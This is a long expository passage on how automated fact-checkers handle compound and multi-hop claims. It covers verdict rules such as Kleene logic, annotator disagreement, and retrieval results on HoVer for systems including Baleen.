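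A cleaner comparison comes from logic. Ibragimov, Jentzen and Kuckuck (2025), in *On the logical skills of large language models*, generated statements of the form "there exist sets A, B and C such that A is an element of B, and B is an element of C", with anything from two to ten conjuncts. Half of the statements were true, so guessing would score 50%. The models had to answer yes or no straight away. As conjuncts were the only thing piling up, the decline is easy to see:

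| Conjuncts | GPT-4o (November 2024) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 91.5% | 87.8% |
| 6 | 80.6% | 84.0% |
| 8 | 73.7% | 82.2% |
| 10 | 70.8% | 75.0% |

This tests logic rather than fact-checking, since no evidence is involved. The falsehood usually lies in a combination of conjuncts. "A is in B", "B is in C" and "C is in A" are each possible, but set theory doesn't allow all three at once. A model has to consider all three together to detect the contradiction, whereas a compound factual claim can be false because of one part alone. In both cases, a quick overall judgement gets less reliable as there is more to check.

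Giving models time to reason removed most of the difficulty. On a harder set, with 6 to 14 conjuncts and up to four negations, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 56.5% at its lowest reasoning setting and 96.5% at its highest. OpenAI's o1 had the best score, 98.5%. Those models are from around the start of 2025, so reasoning models have been able to handle long conjunctions for some time. A verifier that runs a cheap model with little reasoning may still struggle with them.

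The effect of the false part's position is harder to study. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) measured how well several methods detect errors at different points in a long answer. But errors tend to become more frequent towards the end of an answer, and the statements there also differ in content from those at the start. A clean test would move the same false part from first to last within a claim and change nothing else.

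### People miss false details too

The annotators of the *FEVEROUS* dataset had the same trouble, although they had passed a screening and two rounds of practice. The dataset's claims are on average nearly three times as long as FEVER's, and many combine several facts. The guidelines required annotators to find evidence for every piece of information before marking a claim Supported, while one refuted part was enough for Refuted.

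To measure consistency, the team had more than one annotator label about 8,500 of the claims. Agreement on the verdict was 0.65 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In about two-thirds of the disagreements between pairs of annotators, one chose Supported and the other Refuted. The team traced these to four causes: long claims with a refutable detail that an annotator overlooked, miscounted table cells, pages that were hard to find, and accidents.

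When two annotators had selected identical evidence, their agreement rose to 0.92. This suggests that people made mistakes mainly while gathering evidence, whereas Columbia's baseline made them after it had the evidence. The two failures may be more similar than they seem, because an annotator who overlooks a detail never searches for the sentence that refutes it. The team doesn't report how many disagreements each cause produced, so there is no human error rate to compare with the verifiers' figures. The annotators were also trained, had a search tool, and were paid to check every part of a claim. Someone scrolling past the same claim has less reason to check the one false detail.

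## What should the verdict be when one part cannot be verified?

Even a verifier that checks every part of a claim often finds evidence for some parts but none for or against the rest.

### Combining true, false and unknown parts

The usual rule is to label a compound claim Refuted if any part is false, Supported if every part is true, and Not Enough Info otherwise. This extends the rule that Hidey and colleagues used for their conjunctions by allowing a part to be "unknown". *LOREN* (2020), a verifier that judges a claim phrase by phrase, also follows the extended rule. Refuted takes priority over Not Enough Info because one part known to be false makes the whole claim false, even if another part can't be checked.

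This is how "and" works in the strong version of a three-valued logic named after the logician Stephen Kleene. If true counts as 1, unknown as ½ and false as 0, the whole claim takes the lowest value among its parts:

value of the claim = minimum of the values of its parts

*Many-Valued Logics* also describes a weak version. Unlike the strong one, it makes the result unknown whenever any input is unknown.

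| One part | Other part | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Supported | Supported |
| True | Unknown | Not Enough Info | Not Enough Info |
| True | False | Refuted | Refuted |
| Unknown | Unknown | Not Enough Info | Not Enough Info |
| Unknown | False | **Refuted** | **Not Enough Info** |
| False | False | Refuted | Refuted |

The weak version suits sentences that may have no truth value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic* traces it to Dmitri Bochvar's 1938 work on paradoxes such as "This sentence is false." But an unverified part of a factual claim is either true or false, even if the verifier hasn't determined which. Whichever it is, a false part elsewhere makes the whole claim false, so the strong version is the right one for fact-checking.

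Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) explicitly gave the strong rule to the annotators of *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. Under this rule, a claim with a refuted part and an unknown part is refuted, and a claim with a supported part and an unknown part lacks enough evidence. The language model prompt in *DecomposeRL* (2026) is less exact. It calls for Refuted if an answer contradicts any part, and for Not Enough Info if some parts have no answer. A claim with one contradicted part and one unanswered part meets both conditions, and the prompt doesn't specify which label takes priority.

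### What an uncheckable phrase does to the verdict

Adding an uncheckable phrase to a true claim should change the verdict from Supported to Not Enough Info under either version. If the verifier still returns Supported, the attacker has gotten it to approve an invented detail.

The choice of rule matters when the original claim is false. For example, someone could take the false claim that Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers and add that he thought of his stage name on a train. The strong rule still gives Refuted, but the weak rule gives Not Enough Info. Under the weak rule, anyone could therefore keep a false claim from being refuted by adding an unverifiable detail.

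Hidey and colleagues tested only the attack on true claims, using their 50 claims with an uncheckable phrase. In "Home for the Holidays stars an actress born in Georgia", for example, that phrase is "born in Georgia". The baseline got this claim wrong even though it had retrieved the correct evidence. On the claims released for development, the baseline gave the right verdict for 48% and the repaired system for 80%.

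That gain is hard to interpret, because a program that always answered Not Enough Info would have scored 100%. The repaired system may have just given that answer more often, which would also fit its lower accuracy on multi-hop claims, most of which were Supported or Refuted. It didn't give that answer indiscriminately, though, since its accuracy on FEVER's ordinary development claims was 76.7%, against 74.6% for the baseline. A better test would pair each lengthened claim with its original and give credit only if the verifier answered Supported to the original and Not Enough Info to the longer version.

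The test also depends on its evidence source, because FEVER uses only the introductions of Wikipedia pages. For example, the detail added to the claim about Duff McKagan's citizenship, that he was born in Seattle, is true and was uncheckable only because of this limit. A current language model might have learned McKagan's birthplace in training or might find it on the web. It would then answer Supported, which is factually correct but doesn't match the label.

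Some recent verifiers guard against this attack. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, a program checks the model's verdict against fixed rules and replaces it with Not Enough Info if it fails. A Supported verdict stands only if the model reports that the evidence covers the claim's assertions. A Refuted verdict needs only one passage that the model judged to contradict the claim, with a confidence of at least 0.6. These rules have much the same effect as the strong rule without splitting the claim, but they rely on the model to notice what the evidence leaves out.

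Another of their rules could make the weak version possible again. If a claim contains wording such as "said" or "according to", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who made the statement, what they said and when. This check can block a Refuted verdict as well as a Supported one, so a falsehood attributed to an untraceable source might be labelled Not Enough Info. That is reasonable if the question is who said it, but less so if readers will remember only the falsehood.

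*TRUST Agents* (2026) has a different weak point, which is its fallback rule. Its verifier turns the claim into a logical formula, so it can handle "or", "not" and "if" as well as "and". When it can't parse the formula, it takes a majority vote over the parts. Two true parts would then outvote a false one, so an attacker could get a false claim accepted by wording it awkwardly enough to break the parser.

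### "A film" and "the film"

The truth table requires each part to be true or false by itself. Jiang and colleagues had difficulty meeting this requirement when they labelled HoVer, their multi-hop dataset. They discuss the claim "Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie directed by an American director", paired with evidence that the English director Christopher Nolan made *The Dark Knight* in 2010.

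A verifier might split this into "Bale starred in a 2010 film" and "its director was American", find the second part false, and answer Refuted. Jiang and colleagues argue for Not Enough Info, because Bale could have starred in another 2010 film by an American. In fact he did: *The Fighter*, directed by David O. Russell. (*The Dark Knight* actually came out in 2008, so the evidence in the example is itself wrong.)

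The error comes from the way the claim was split. "Its director was American" is neither true nor false until someone settles which film "it" refers to. The claim only requires that at least one film meets all the conditions, so the verifier has to check them film by film. For each film it takes the minimum, as before. Across films it takes the maximum, because one success is enough:

value of the claim = maximum over films of (minimum over the conditions)

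The Nolan film scores 0 because its director was English. Films that the verifier hasn't examined score ½. The maximum is ½, so the verdict is Not Enough Info. To refute the claim, the verifier would have to rule out every film that Bale made in 2010. A propagandist can exploit this by replacing a name with an open description, which makes a false claim much harder to refute.

Changing "a" to "the" doesn't reliably solve the problem, because writers don't use "the" so strictly. Read strictly, "The 2010 film starring Christian Bale had an American director" is about one particular film, and if he had made only one that year, an English director would refute the claim. But one HoVer claim describes "the film Roger Yuan appeared in" as an American director's first film, although the Wikipedia text supplied with it lists four films with Yuan, including *Batman Begins* and *Skyfall*. The claim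 is labelled Supported because it is true of *Shanghai Noon*, which makes sense only if "the film" means "a film".

Suppose the same claim had said "Danish" instead of "American". If "the film" means *Shanghai Noon*, the claim is Refuted. If it means any film with Yuan in it, the verdict is Not Enough Info until someone checks Yuan's other films. A strict reader might reject the claim as faulty, since the description doesn't identify a single film.

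The word "a" can also be harmless, as in another HoVer claim that calls *Shanghai Noon* the first film of "a Danish film director". The claim names the film, and the film's page identifies Tom Dey as the director making his debut, so he is the only candidate. A verifier has to determine how many people or things could fit a description, and the word "a" is only a clue.

### When does missing evidence count against a claim?

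To settle such cases, Jiang and colleagues asked annotators whether the claim could be true given the evidence. If it could, the annotators were to choose Not Enough Info. They could also use common sense, such as the fact that a person has only one birthplace.

Claims about schools are less clear-cut. One claim gave the wrong school for the actress Emilia Fox, but she could have attended both. Another placed two colleges in Pennsylvania when their pages put them in Vermont and Illinois. Jiang and colleagues list this second claim as ambiguous, even though it seems to contradict the pages, because refuting it takes outside knowledge of geography.

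HoVer had five people label each claim and kept only the claims on which at least three agreed, which removed 2,222. But when another annotator labelled a sample of 100, only 63% of the labels matched. Merging Refuted and Not Enough Info into a single label, Not-Supported, as HoVer does, raised the figure to 90%. So 27 of the 37 mismatches were between those two verdicts, and only 10 were about whether the evidence supported the claim.

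With only two labels, the strong and weak rules give the same result, and adding an uncheckable phrase to a false claim no longer changes its verdict. But a true claim with one unconfirmed detail gets the same verdict as a false one. *EX-FEVER* (2023), a later multi-hop dataset, returned to three labels and criticised HoVer's choice as an oversimplification. It avoids some of the disputes through the way it was built. Annotators took some Supported claims that need three documents, removed one document from each, and relabelled the claims Not Enough Info. This works only if the verifier cannot find the removed document. A verifier that does find it will be marked wrong for correctly answering Supported.

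Giving contradicted and unmentioned claims the same verdict makes more sense when checking a summary against its source than when checking a claim about the world. A summary shouldn't contain either kind of claim. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses "Not Fully Supported" whether the source contradicts part of a claim or doesn't mention it.

*FEVEROUS* kept three labels and asked annotators whether they would consider themselves misled by the claim, given the evidence they found. If so, the claim is Refuted. The guidelines apply this to "Lamb owned five sheep" when the evidence mentions "many barnyard animals, including two hens and four sheep". A fifth sheep is possible, but most readers would feel misled. For the claim that Shakira has type 2 diabetes, with evidence that she developed diabetes at the age of 10, the guidelines call for Not Enough Info, because only someone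 with specialist knowledge would see the problem. This question gives more natural verdicts than HoVer's, but the answer depends on what each annotator knows and expects. In a third of the disagreements between pairs of annotators, one had chosen Not Enough Info, although only 5% of the dataset has that label.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues based the verdict on whether evidence should exist if the claim were true. One claim they considered was that India's government had announced an internet shutdown to prevent panic about the coronavirus. Annotators found no such announcement. The right label was "not enough evidence" because the government did not publish regular announcements in English. If it had, the lack of an announcement would have refuted the claim. This is the most defensible of the three approaches because it gives a reason for treating missing evidence as refutation in one case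 and not in another. It also takes the most work, since the verifier has to find out where the evidence would have appeared.

Developers now have to write such rules into prompts, and they still disagree. The prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) allows a model to refute a claim only if the evidence contains an explicit statement incompatible with it. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) instead counts a claim as refuted if a thorough search finds nothing to support it. The table applies each rule to "Shakira is Canadian", given evidence that she is Colombian and no mention of Canada. The guidelines for FEVER, FEVEROUS and AVeriTeC discuss this example, and the other verdicts follow from the stated rules.

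| Rule used in | What refutes a claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Strong evidence that it is false | Not Enough Info |
| HoVer | Evidence that makes it impossible | Not Enough Info |
| *LLMpedia* | An explicit, incompatible statement | Not Enough Info |
| *FEVEROUS* | Evidence that it would mislead a reader | Refuted |
| AVeriTeC | A contradiction, or silence where evidence should exist | Refuted |
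| *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* | A contradiction, or a thorough search without support | Refuted |

A verifier that learned one convention will therefore lose marks on a dataset that uses another, even if it reads the evidence perfectly.

Under the last rule in the table, the verdict on a compound claim can also depend on whether the verifier splits it first. Suppose a claim has one confirmed part and one part that a thorough search can't confirm. Judged as a whole, the claim has partial support, which makes it "uncertain" under the same definitions. If the verifier splits it first, the unconfirmed part counts as refuted, and one refuted part refutes the whole claim. An attacker could then get a true claim refuted by adding a detail that nobody has recorded.

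### Verdicts for partly true claims

Another option is a separate verdict for claims that are only partly supported. *WiCE* (Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared sentences from Wikipedia with the web articles they cite. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into parts, three on average, and crowd workers judged every part. A sentence counted as Supported if all its parts were supported, Not-Supported if none had any support, and Partially-Supported otherwise.

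In the development set, 33.0% of sentences were Supported, 54.7% were Partially-Supported and 12.3% were Not-Supported. Kamoi and colleagues point out that a typical entailment dataset would label both Partially-Supported and Not-Supported sentences "neutral", which would give two-thirds of the sentences the same uninformative label. These shares don't describe Wikipedia as a whole, because the team first removed sentences that a model judged fully supported.

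A Partially-Supported verdict helps an editor fix a citation, but it is a poor defence against an attack because it doesn't distinguish a false part from an unconfirmed one. An attacker who hides one false part among several true ones would get this much milder verdict instead of Refuted.

AVeriTeC has a fourth label, "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which applies to between 6% and 8% of its claims. It covers claims on which sources disagree and those that are technically true but leave out important context. Annotators did not use it for claims that mixed true and false parts. They split these into separate claims where they could, and otherwise marked the whole claim as refuted. For example, "Poland has had no terror attacks" was true of the years before 2015 but not of later ones, so it is refuted under the guidelines.

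Conflicting evidence also differs from missing evidence, because the verifier has found evidence both for and against the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues relabel conflicting evidence as Not Enough Info when they test on datasets with three labels, which hides the difference. Some logicians keep the two apart with a four-valued system, whose values are "true", "false", "both" and "neither". Without "both", the system becomes Kleene's strong three-valued logic.

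Professional fact-checkers use mixed ratings too. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, rates a statement "Half True" if it is partly accurate but leaves out important details, which is similar to AVeriTeC's cherry-picking label. Snopes uses "Mixture" for claims with significant elements of both truth and falsehood. Under AVeriTeC's guidelines, annotators would label such a claim refuted or split it up.

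A mixed rating shows that something is wrong with a claim, but readers also need to know which part. Kamoi and colleagues had annotators mark the unsupported words. In partially supported parts, these made up about a quarter of the text. For the claim that Duff McKagan is an American citizen born in Seattle, a verifier could likewise confirm his citizenship and flag only "born in Seattle".

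## Why does the search for evidence fail as hops are added?

A multi-hop claim can leave out the name needed to find the evidence. The HoVer dataset is useful for measuring the effect because Jiang and colleagues lengthened many of its 26,171 claims step by step, producing two-, three- and four-hop versions of the same statement.

### How HoVer hides a name

Crowd workers first turned questions and answers from an older dataset, HotpotQA, into claims that need two Wikipedia articles to verify. To add a hop, the team took a name in the claim and looked for other articles that link to that name's page. A worker picked one of these articles and used it to write a description that replaced the name. The team excluded articles whose titles already appeared in the text of the existing evidence, so finding that evidence doesn't lead straight to the new article.

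One two-hop claim is that Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a car introduced for the 2006 model year, in the NASCAR Sprint Cup Series. Checking it requires the pages on Carpentier and the Ford Fusion, and the claim names both.

The three-hop version describes the driver as "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". The page on that season identifies him as Carpentier. Carpentier's page is now the hard one to find. It still mentions the same car and racing series as the claim, but so do the pages of other drivers, such as Trevor Bayne, who also drove a Ford Fusion in NASCAR's top series.

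One four-hop version replaces the car's name as well, calling it the model that Trevor Bayne drives. Carpentier's page now has little in common with the claim beyond driving in the NASCAR Sprint Cup. The Ford Fusion page matches the claim on the car's 2006 introduction, but so would the page of any other car introduced that year.

| Page needed | Named in two-hop claim | Named in three-hop claim | Named in four-hop claim |
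|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Fusion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patrick Carpentier | Yes | No | No |
| 1997 CART season | Not needed | Yes | Yes |
| Trevor Bayne | Not needed | Not needed | Yes |

A four-hop claim can take fewer than four searches in a row. Here a verifier can look up Bayne and the 1997 season together, then the car and Carpentier together. Another four-hop version keeps the car's name but describes the season by its last race, the 1997 Marlboro 500. This makes the chain longer, because the verifier has to go from the race to the season to Carpentier.

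### Do errors simply multiply?

Jiang and colleagues tested a retriever that ranks Wikipedia pages by the words and word pairs they share with the claim. The table gives the share of supported claims for which the top-ranked pages included every page needed.

| Pages kept | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 53.4% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| 25 | 66.2% | 24.9% | 6.8% |
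| 100 | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |

When the search keeps five pages, as the original FEVER baseline does, it almost never succeeds on a four-hop claim. Keeping 100 pages helps, but gives the later stages far more text to sort through.

Some decline is inevitable, since there are more pages to miss. Suppose the retriever finds each page independently with probability p. The two-hop result in the top 100 gives p² = 0.80, so p is about 0.89. The same rate would predict:

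- three hops: 0.89³ ≈ 72% (observed: 39%)
- four hops: 0.89⁴ ≈ 64% (observed: 16%)

The real results are much worse, so the pages must have become harder to find. We can estimate how much harder by assuming that the retriever still finds each page named in the claim at a rate of 0.89, and solving for h, the rate for hidden pages. The three-hop Carpentier claim names two pages and hides one, so 0.80 × h = 0.39, and the retriever finds the hidden page about 49% of the time. With two hidden pages in a four-hop claim, 0.80 × h² = 0.16, which gives 44%. Replacing a name with a description therefore cuts the chance of finding its page roughly in half. The estimate is rough because some four-hop claims hide only one of the needed pages, and because claims also get longer, from an average of 19 words and punctuation marks at two hops to 32 at four.

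The assumption of independence could also be wrong, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The retriever found both pages for 80% of two-hop claims, so it missed each page at most 20% of the time. If the pages for four-hop claims were no harder to find, at most 80% of those claims would be missing a page, even if no claim were missing more than one. The retriever would then find all four pages for at least 20% of claims, but it did so for only 16%. That margin is small for a few hundred claims, but the 20% figure assumes the worst possible case.

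The 2018 FEVER results that Hidey and colleagues report show the same pattern. The system found all the evidence for 86% of claims that needed one sentence of evidence. If it found each further sentence independently at the same rate, it would find all the evidence for 74% of claims that needed two sentences and 64% of those that needed three. It actually did so for 17% of claims that needed two and 3% of those that needed three or more. This comparison is less clean, because evidence sentences can come from the same page and because FEVER gave the system few claims with several evidence sentences to learn from.

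When each page is hard to find, multiplying the chances still makes finding all of them much less likely. In *Breaking the Static Graph*, Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several retrievers on 1,000 three- and four-hop HoVer claims and kept only the top five passages. They report the average share of needed passages found and the share of claims for which the retriever found them all. The last column shows the second figure as multiplication would predict it from the first, with the value for four passages followed by the value for three.

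| Retriever | Needed passages found | Claims with all of them | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 50.8% | 8.2% | 7–13% |
| OpenAI embeddings | 65.7% | 22.1% | 19–28% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 71.2% | 34.8% | 26–36% |
| CatRAG | 76.8% | 42.5% | 35–45% |

All four results fall within the predicted range. A retriever can therefore score reasonably well on average while failing to complete most chains. The second row uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, which let a search match passages that use different words. Embeddings help, but a passage about Carpentier isn't especially close in meaning to a description of a 1997 rookie.

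The last two retrievers use a graph that connects passages to the people, places and things in them. They start from the entities most relevant to the claim and spread a score along the connections, so they can reach a page that shares no words with the claim. But the score tends to concentrate on heavily connected entities. Lau and colleagues give the example of a question about which university Marie Curie's doctoral adviser attended. The score goes to radioactivity instead of to her adviser, Gabriel Lippmann. Their own system, CatRAG, first has a language model rate the connections for relevance. It still missed part of the chain for more than half the claims, even though it searched only 9,440 passages rather than all of Wikipedia.

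### Searching in rounds

Iterative retrieval searches several times and uses what it finds to write the next query. Khattab, Potts and Zaharia (2021), in *Baleen*, illustrate it with a HoVer claim that the most valuable player (MVP) of a game umpired by Red Flaherty entered the Baseball Hall of Fame:

1. Search with the claim itself. This finds Flaherty's page, which lists the World Series he umpired: 1955, 1958, 1965 and 1970.
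2. Add that sentence to the claim and search again. This finds the page on the 1965 World Series, whose MVP was Sandy Koufax.
3. Add that sentence and search again. This finds Koufax's page, which confirms that he is in the Hall of Fame.
4. Give the claim and the collected sentences to the model that decides the verdict.

A mistake in the first round carries over into every later query. If the system confuses Red Flaherty with Robert Flaherty, a film director, its next query will contain a sentence about films. Even if it finds the right Flaherty, it can follow a different World Series from the one the annotators chose. The MVP of the 1958 series was Bob Turley, who never entered the Hall of Fame, so a verifier that followed that series could reject a true claim using accurate evidence. If it followed the 1970 series, it would find Brooks Robinson, who is in the Hall of Fame, and reach the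 right verdict. But it would get no credit for its evidence, because the annotators had marked the pages leading to Koufax.

One safeguard is to keep several candidates after each round. Following 25 passages separately through four rounds would create up to 25⁴ chains (about 390,000). Baleen avoids this by picking the most relevant sentences from all 25 and adding them to a single query.

That creates another difficulty, because the query now mentions four World Series and the Hall of Fame, and no single page should match all of it. Baleen compares each word in the query with every word on a page and keeps the best match. It then adds up only the strongest of these matches:

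page score = sum of the k highest word-match scores

The page on the 1965 World Series can then rank highly without mentioning the Hall of Fame. (Baleen scores the original claim and the added sentences separately, then adds the two results.)

Training such a system takes some care because HoVer lists the pages needed but not the order in which to find them. Khattab and colleagues used a partly trained retriever to choose the order, taking whichever needed page it already ranked highly as the next training target.

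The results below again give the share of supported claims with every needed page in the top 100. Baleen collects its 100 passages in four rounds of 25.

| System | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching, one search | 80.0% | 39.2% | 15.6% |
| ColBERT-Hop, iterative | 95.8% | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| Baleen | 97.7% | 93.1% | 85.1% |
| Baleen, combined version | 99.2% | 94.4% | 90.0% |

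Searching in rounds isn't enough by itself. ColBERT-Hop also searches in rounds and uses a strong neural retriever, but it lacks Baleen's selective matching and doesn't learn the hop order as Baleen does. Baleen's four-hop result fell to 73.4% without selective matching, and to 65.6% when a hand-written rule replaced the learned order.

Baleen's results still fall faster as hops are added than they would if the success rates simply multiplied. Its two-hop result would imply 95% at four hops, ten points above the actual figure. The gap for word matching was 48 points, so Baleen removed most of the extra difficulty of finding a hidden page.

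Another approach uses all the clues about a missing name at once. *ClaimPKG* (Pham, Nguyen and Bui, 2025) uses a small language model to rewrite the claim as a set of relations and label anything unnamed as "unknown". The system then searches a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as relations, for candidates connected to the named items. In the three-hop Carpentier claim, the unknown driver has links to the 1997 CART season, the Ford Fusion and the NASCAR series. Someone connected to all three is a better candidate than someone connected to one. This makes a single misleading clue less harmful, but it works only if the graph contains the relevant facts.

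### When should the search stop?

Systems tested on HoVer aren't told how many hops a claim needs. Baleen always runs four rounds, which is wasteful for easy claims but prevents it from stopping too early. For four-hop claims, Khattab and colleagues found that it returned exactly the right sentences 4.3% of the time after one round, 28.4% after two, 33.2% after three and 33.3% after four. Most of the gain came from the second round, which fits the Bayne example, where two rounds are enough to find four pages. The final figure is low partly because the measure is strict, and even people scored only 42.1%.

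Search agents are language models that choose their own queries and often decide when to stop searching. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this goes wrong. The paper's program first searches with the claim, then a language model takes notes on the results and writes at most three new queries, for four rounds in all.

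One claim was about the host of a show that had featured a group called LA Urban Rangers. Before any tuning, the model treated its notes as already supporting the claim, so it did not write another query.

The other failure, which is more worrying for compound claims, occurred with a claim that said, among other things, that the Manning Field was named after the American football player Eli Manning. The model copied this into its notes as fact, although none of the retrieved passages had confirmed it. When the notes present an unchecked part of a claim as fact, later queries may skip it, and a verifier that relied on the notes could treat the claim as its own evidence. After training, the model wrote instead that the search results did not mention a field named after Manning.

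*HALT* (2026) proposes a stricter stopping rule. The system lists in advance the fact that each hop should supply, compares every retrieved sentence with each fact, and stops only when every fact has a full match. Stopping at the first match would end the Flaherty search after one page, before it reached Koufax.

HALT deals with questions, which normally have an answer to find. A claim may be false, and then no sentence will match the false part. A verifier that used the strict rule would keep searching for a match, so it would need a limit on the number of rounds and would also need to accept a contradiction as a reason to stop. An attacker could prolong the search by adding a detail that no source records.

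Each extra round takes time because the agent has to wait for one result before it can write the next query. Web search takes up an average of 73% of the running time of research agents based on GPT-5, according to work cited in *SPECHOP* (Saberi, Rezaei and Feizi, 2026). The paper's system predicts each search result and carries on while the real search runs, then discards the work if the prediction was wrong. This cut the time by up to 40% on some question-answering tasks. It makes extra hops faster, but by design it leaves the agent's sequence of steps unchanged, including any mistakes.

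### How much of the gap has closed?

Baleen closed most of the gap in 2021 for a retriever trained on HoVer itself, raising the four-hop result from 16% to 85%, or 90% in its combined version. But it was trained on up to 18,171 claims that Jiang and colleagues had built in the same way as the test claims, so its result doesn't show that a verifier could cope with descriptions an attacker had written in another style. Retrieving 100 passages also leaves much of the selection to do. Baleen identified exactly the right set of pages for 52.6% of four-hop claims, compared with 65.8% for people.

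General-purpose language models have made less progress on this dataset. Ziems and colleagues used two open models with 8 billion parameters and measured recall of the needed passages among the 100 returned:

- Without tuning, the models reached 59.5% and 60.6%.
- With automatically improved instructions, they reached 63.4% and 69.3%.
- With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, the best result was 75.3%.

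These figures come from different claims than Baleen's, so the two can't be compared exactly. Baleen's overall figure of 92.2% is still much higher, although Baleen uses older and smaller models. Ziems and colleagues had only 500 training claims and left the search engine unchanged. The comparison suggests that training a retriever for multi-hop claims can matter more than using a newer language model to write the queries.

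Part of the agents' difficulty was not knowing what to search for next. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had a language model study its own failed attempts and rewrite the instructions. For a similar question-answering task, the original instruction for the second search only asked for a query. The rewritten one is a good description of how to follow a bridge entity. It tells the model not to rephrase the question and to look for something that the first result hints at but the first search didn't find.

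On HoVer, the same method raised the score of Qwen3 8B, one of the small open models that Ziems and colleagues also used, from 35.3 to 52.3. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, from 46.3 to 56.7. Instructions developed with Qwen alone and reused unchanged raised GPT-4.1 Mini to 54.7. GPT-4.1 Mini could evidently search better than it did by default, but its best score was still well short of perfect.

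*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) notes that most search agents trained with reinforcement learning are rewarded for a correct final answer. That reward is a poor signal for HoVer, which has only two verdicts, because a model can guess correctly about half the time after a failed search. Ziems and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding the model for finding the right passages.

None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better. They may also be able to skip some hops because, as Saberi and colleagues point out, an agent can fill in an intermediate step from what its model learned in training. If the model learned that Patrick Carpentier was Rookie of the Year in the 1997 CART season, the agent can search for his name without first having to look it up. An attacker could prevent this by describing someone obscure, or someone who became known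 only after the model's training ended.

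## Do verifiers still fail when they are given all the evidence?

After a verifier finds the right pages, it still has to work out what they imply together. Researchers can test that step separately by skipping the search and giving the verifier the gold evidence.

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues gave all the evidence to BERT, an early neural language model that they had trained on HoVer's claims. They also gave people the evidence for a sample of 100 claims, and trained another version of BERT that received no evidence.

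| Correct verdicts | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, gold evidence | 92.6% | 88.4% | 87.2% |
| BERT, gold evidence | 79.8% | 83.5% | 78.6% |
| BERT, claim only | 57.5% | 67.7% | 63.6% |

BERT was less accurate than people, but its accuracy didn't fall steadily as hops were added. The same system's search did get far worse, so most of the system's trouble with longer chains came from search. Across all claims, the trained model's accuracy dropped from 81.2% to 67.6% when it used the sentences the system had found. Human accuracy dropped only from 90% to 88% when people did their own searching.

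BERT looks a little less steady in light of the table's bottom row, because seeing the evidence added 22 points at two hops but only about 15 at three and four. Part of its score on the longer claims therefore came from clues in their wording.

### Do language models get worse with more hops?

Later studies gave general-purpose language models the gold evidence and asked for a verdict on the whole claim. The first three rows of the table below come from *Navigating the Noisy Crowd* (Gong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), and the last two from *ReflectFact* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026). The scores are macro-F1, which averages a model's performance on the two verdicts. Random guessing would score about 50.

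| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 64.1 | 64.6 | 59.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 67.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| DeBERTaV3, trained on shorter texts | 77.2 | 66.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.7 | 73.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 59.7 |

All five models scored lower at four hops than at two, by 4 to 17 points. Each column covers more than 1,000 claims, so the larger drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern on EX-FEVER, where GPT-4o-mini scored 80.1 at two hops and 72.1 at three.

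DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT, had training data that included FEVER's short claims but not HoVer's long ones. It matched GPT-4o-mini at two hops but lost 17 points as the number of hops increased, while the 2020 BERT model, which was trained on long claims, lost about one. Lack of training on long claims may therefore explain much of DeBERTaV3's decline, though BERT could also have learned clues specific to the HoVer dataset.

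Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues report 64.2, 56.4 and 54.2 for FLAN-T5, a small Google model. *GraphCheck* (Jeon and Lee, 2025) reports 77.6, 66.8 and 63.2 for apparently the same model on the same claims, even though its evidence included irrelevant documents. The gap of 9 to 13 points is as large as the decline, and probably comes from differences in the prompt or in how the researchers presented the evidence. Both papers show the downward trend, so it is more trustworthy than any single score.

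### What does irrelevant text add?

Jeon and Lee's experiment also shows how much a model gains from complete evidence. They gave FLAN-T5 five documents for each claim. In one condition, all five came from a word-matching search. In the other, the five included every gold document, and the search supplied the rest.

| Five documents | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| From search alone | 73.2 | 61.3 | 59.7 |
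| All gold documents included | 77.6 | 66.8 | 63.2 |

Complete evidence raised FLAN-T5's score by only 3 to 6 points, even though the model had rarely had all the evidence before. This kind of search, which returns five pages, almost never finds everything a four-hop claim needs. Better search therefore helps little when a model is this weak at judging long claims.

Irrelevant documents can't explain why the verifier's score fell as the number of hops rose, because two-hop claims had room for three irrelevant documents and four-hop claims had room for only one.

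But gold documents also contain irrelevant sentences. Gong and colleagues tried to address this by adding short summaries to the evidence. Their program picked out keywords in the claim, matched them to each passage, and had a language model summarise the passage's information about the matching keywords. Vicuna then judged the claim from both the summaries and the original text.

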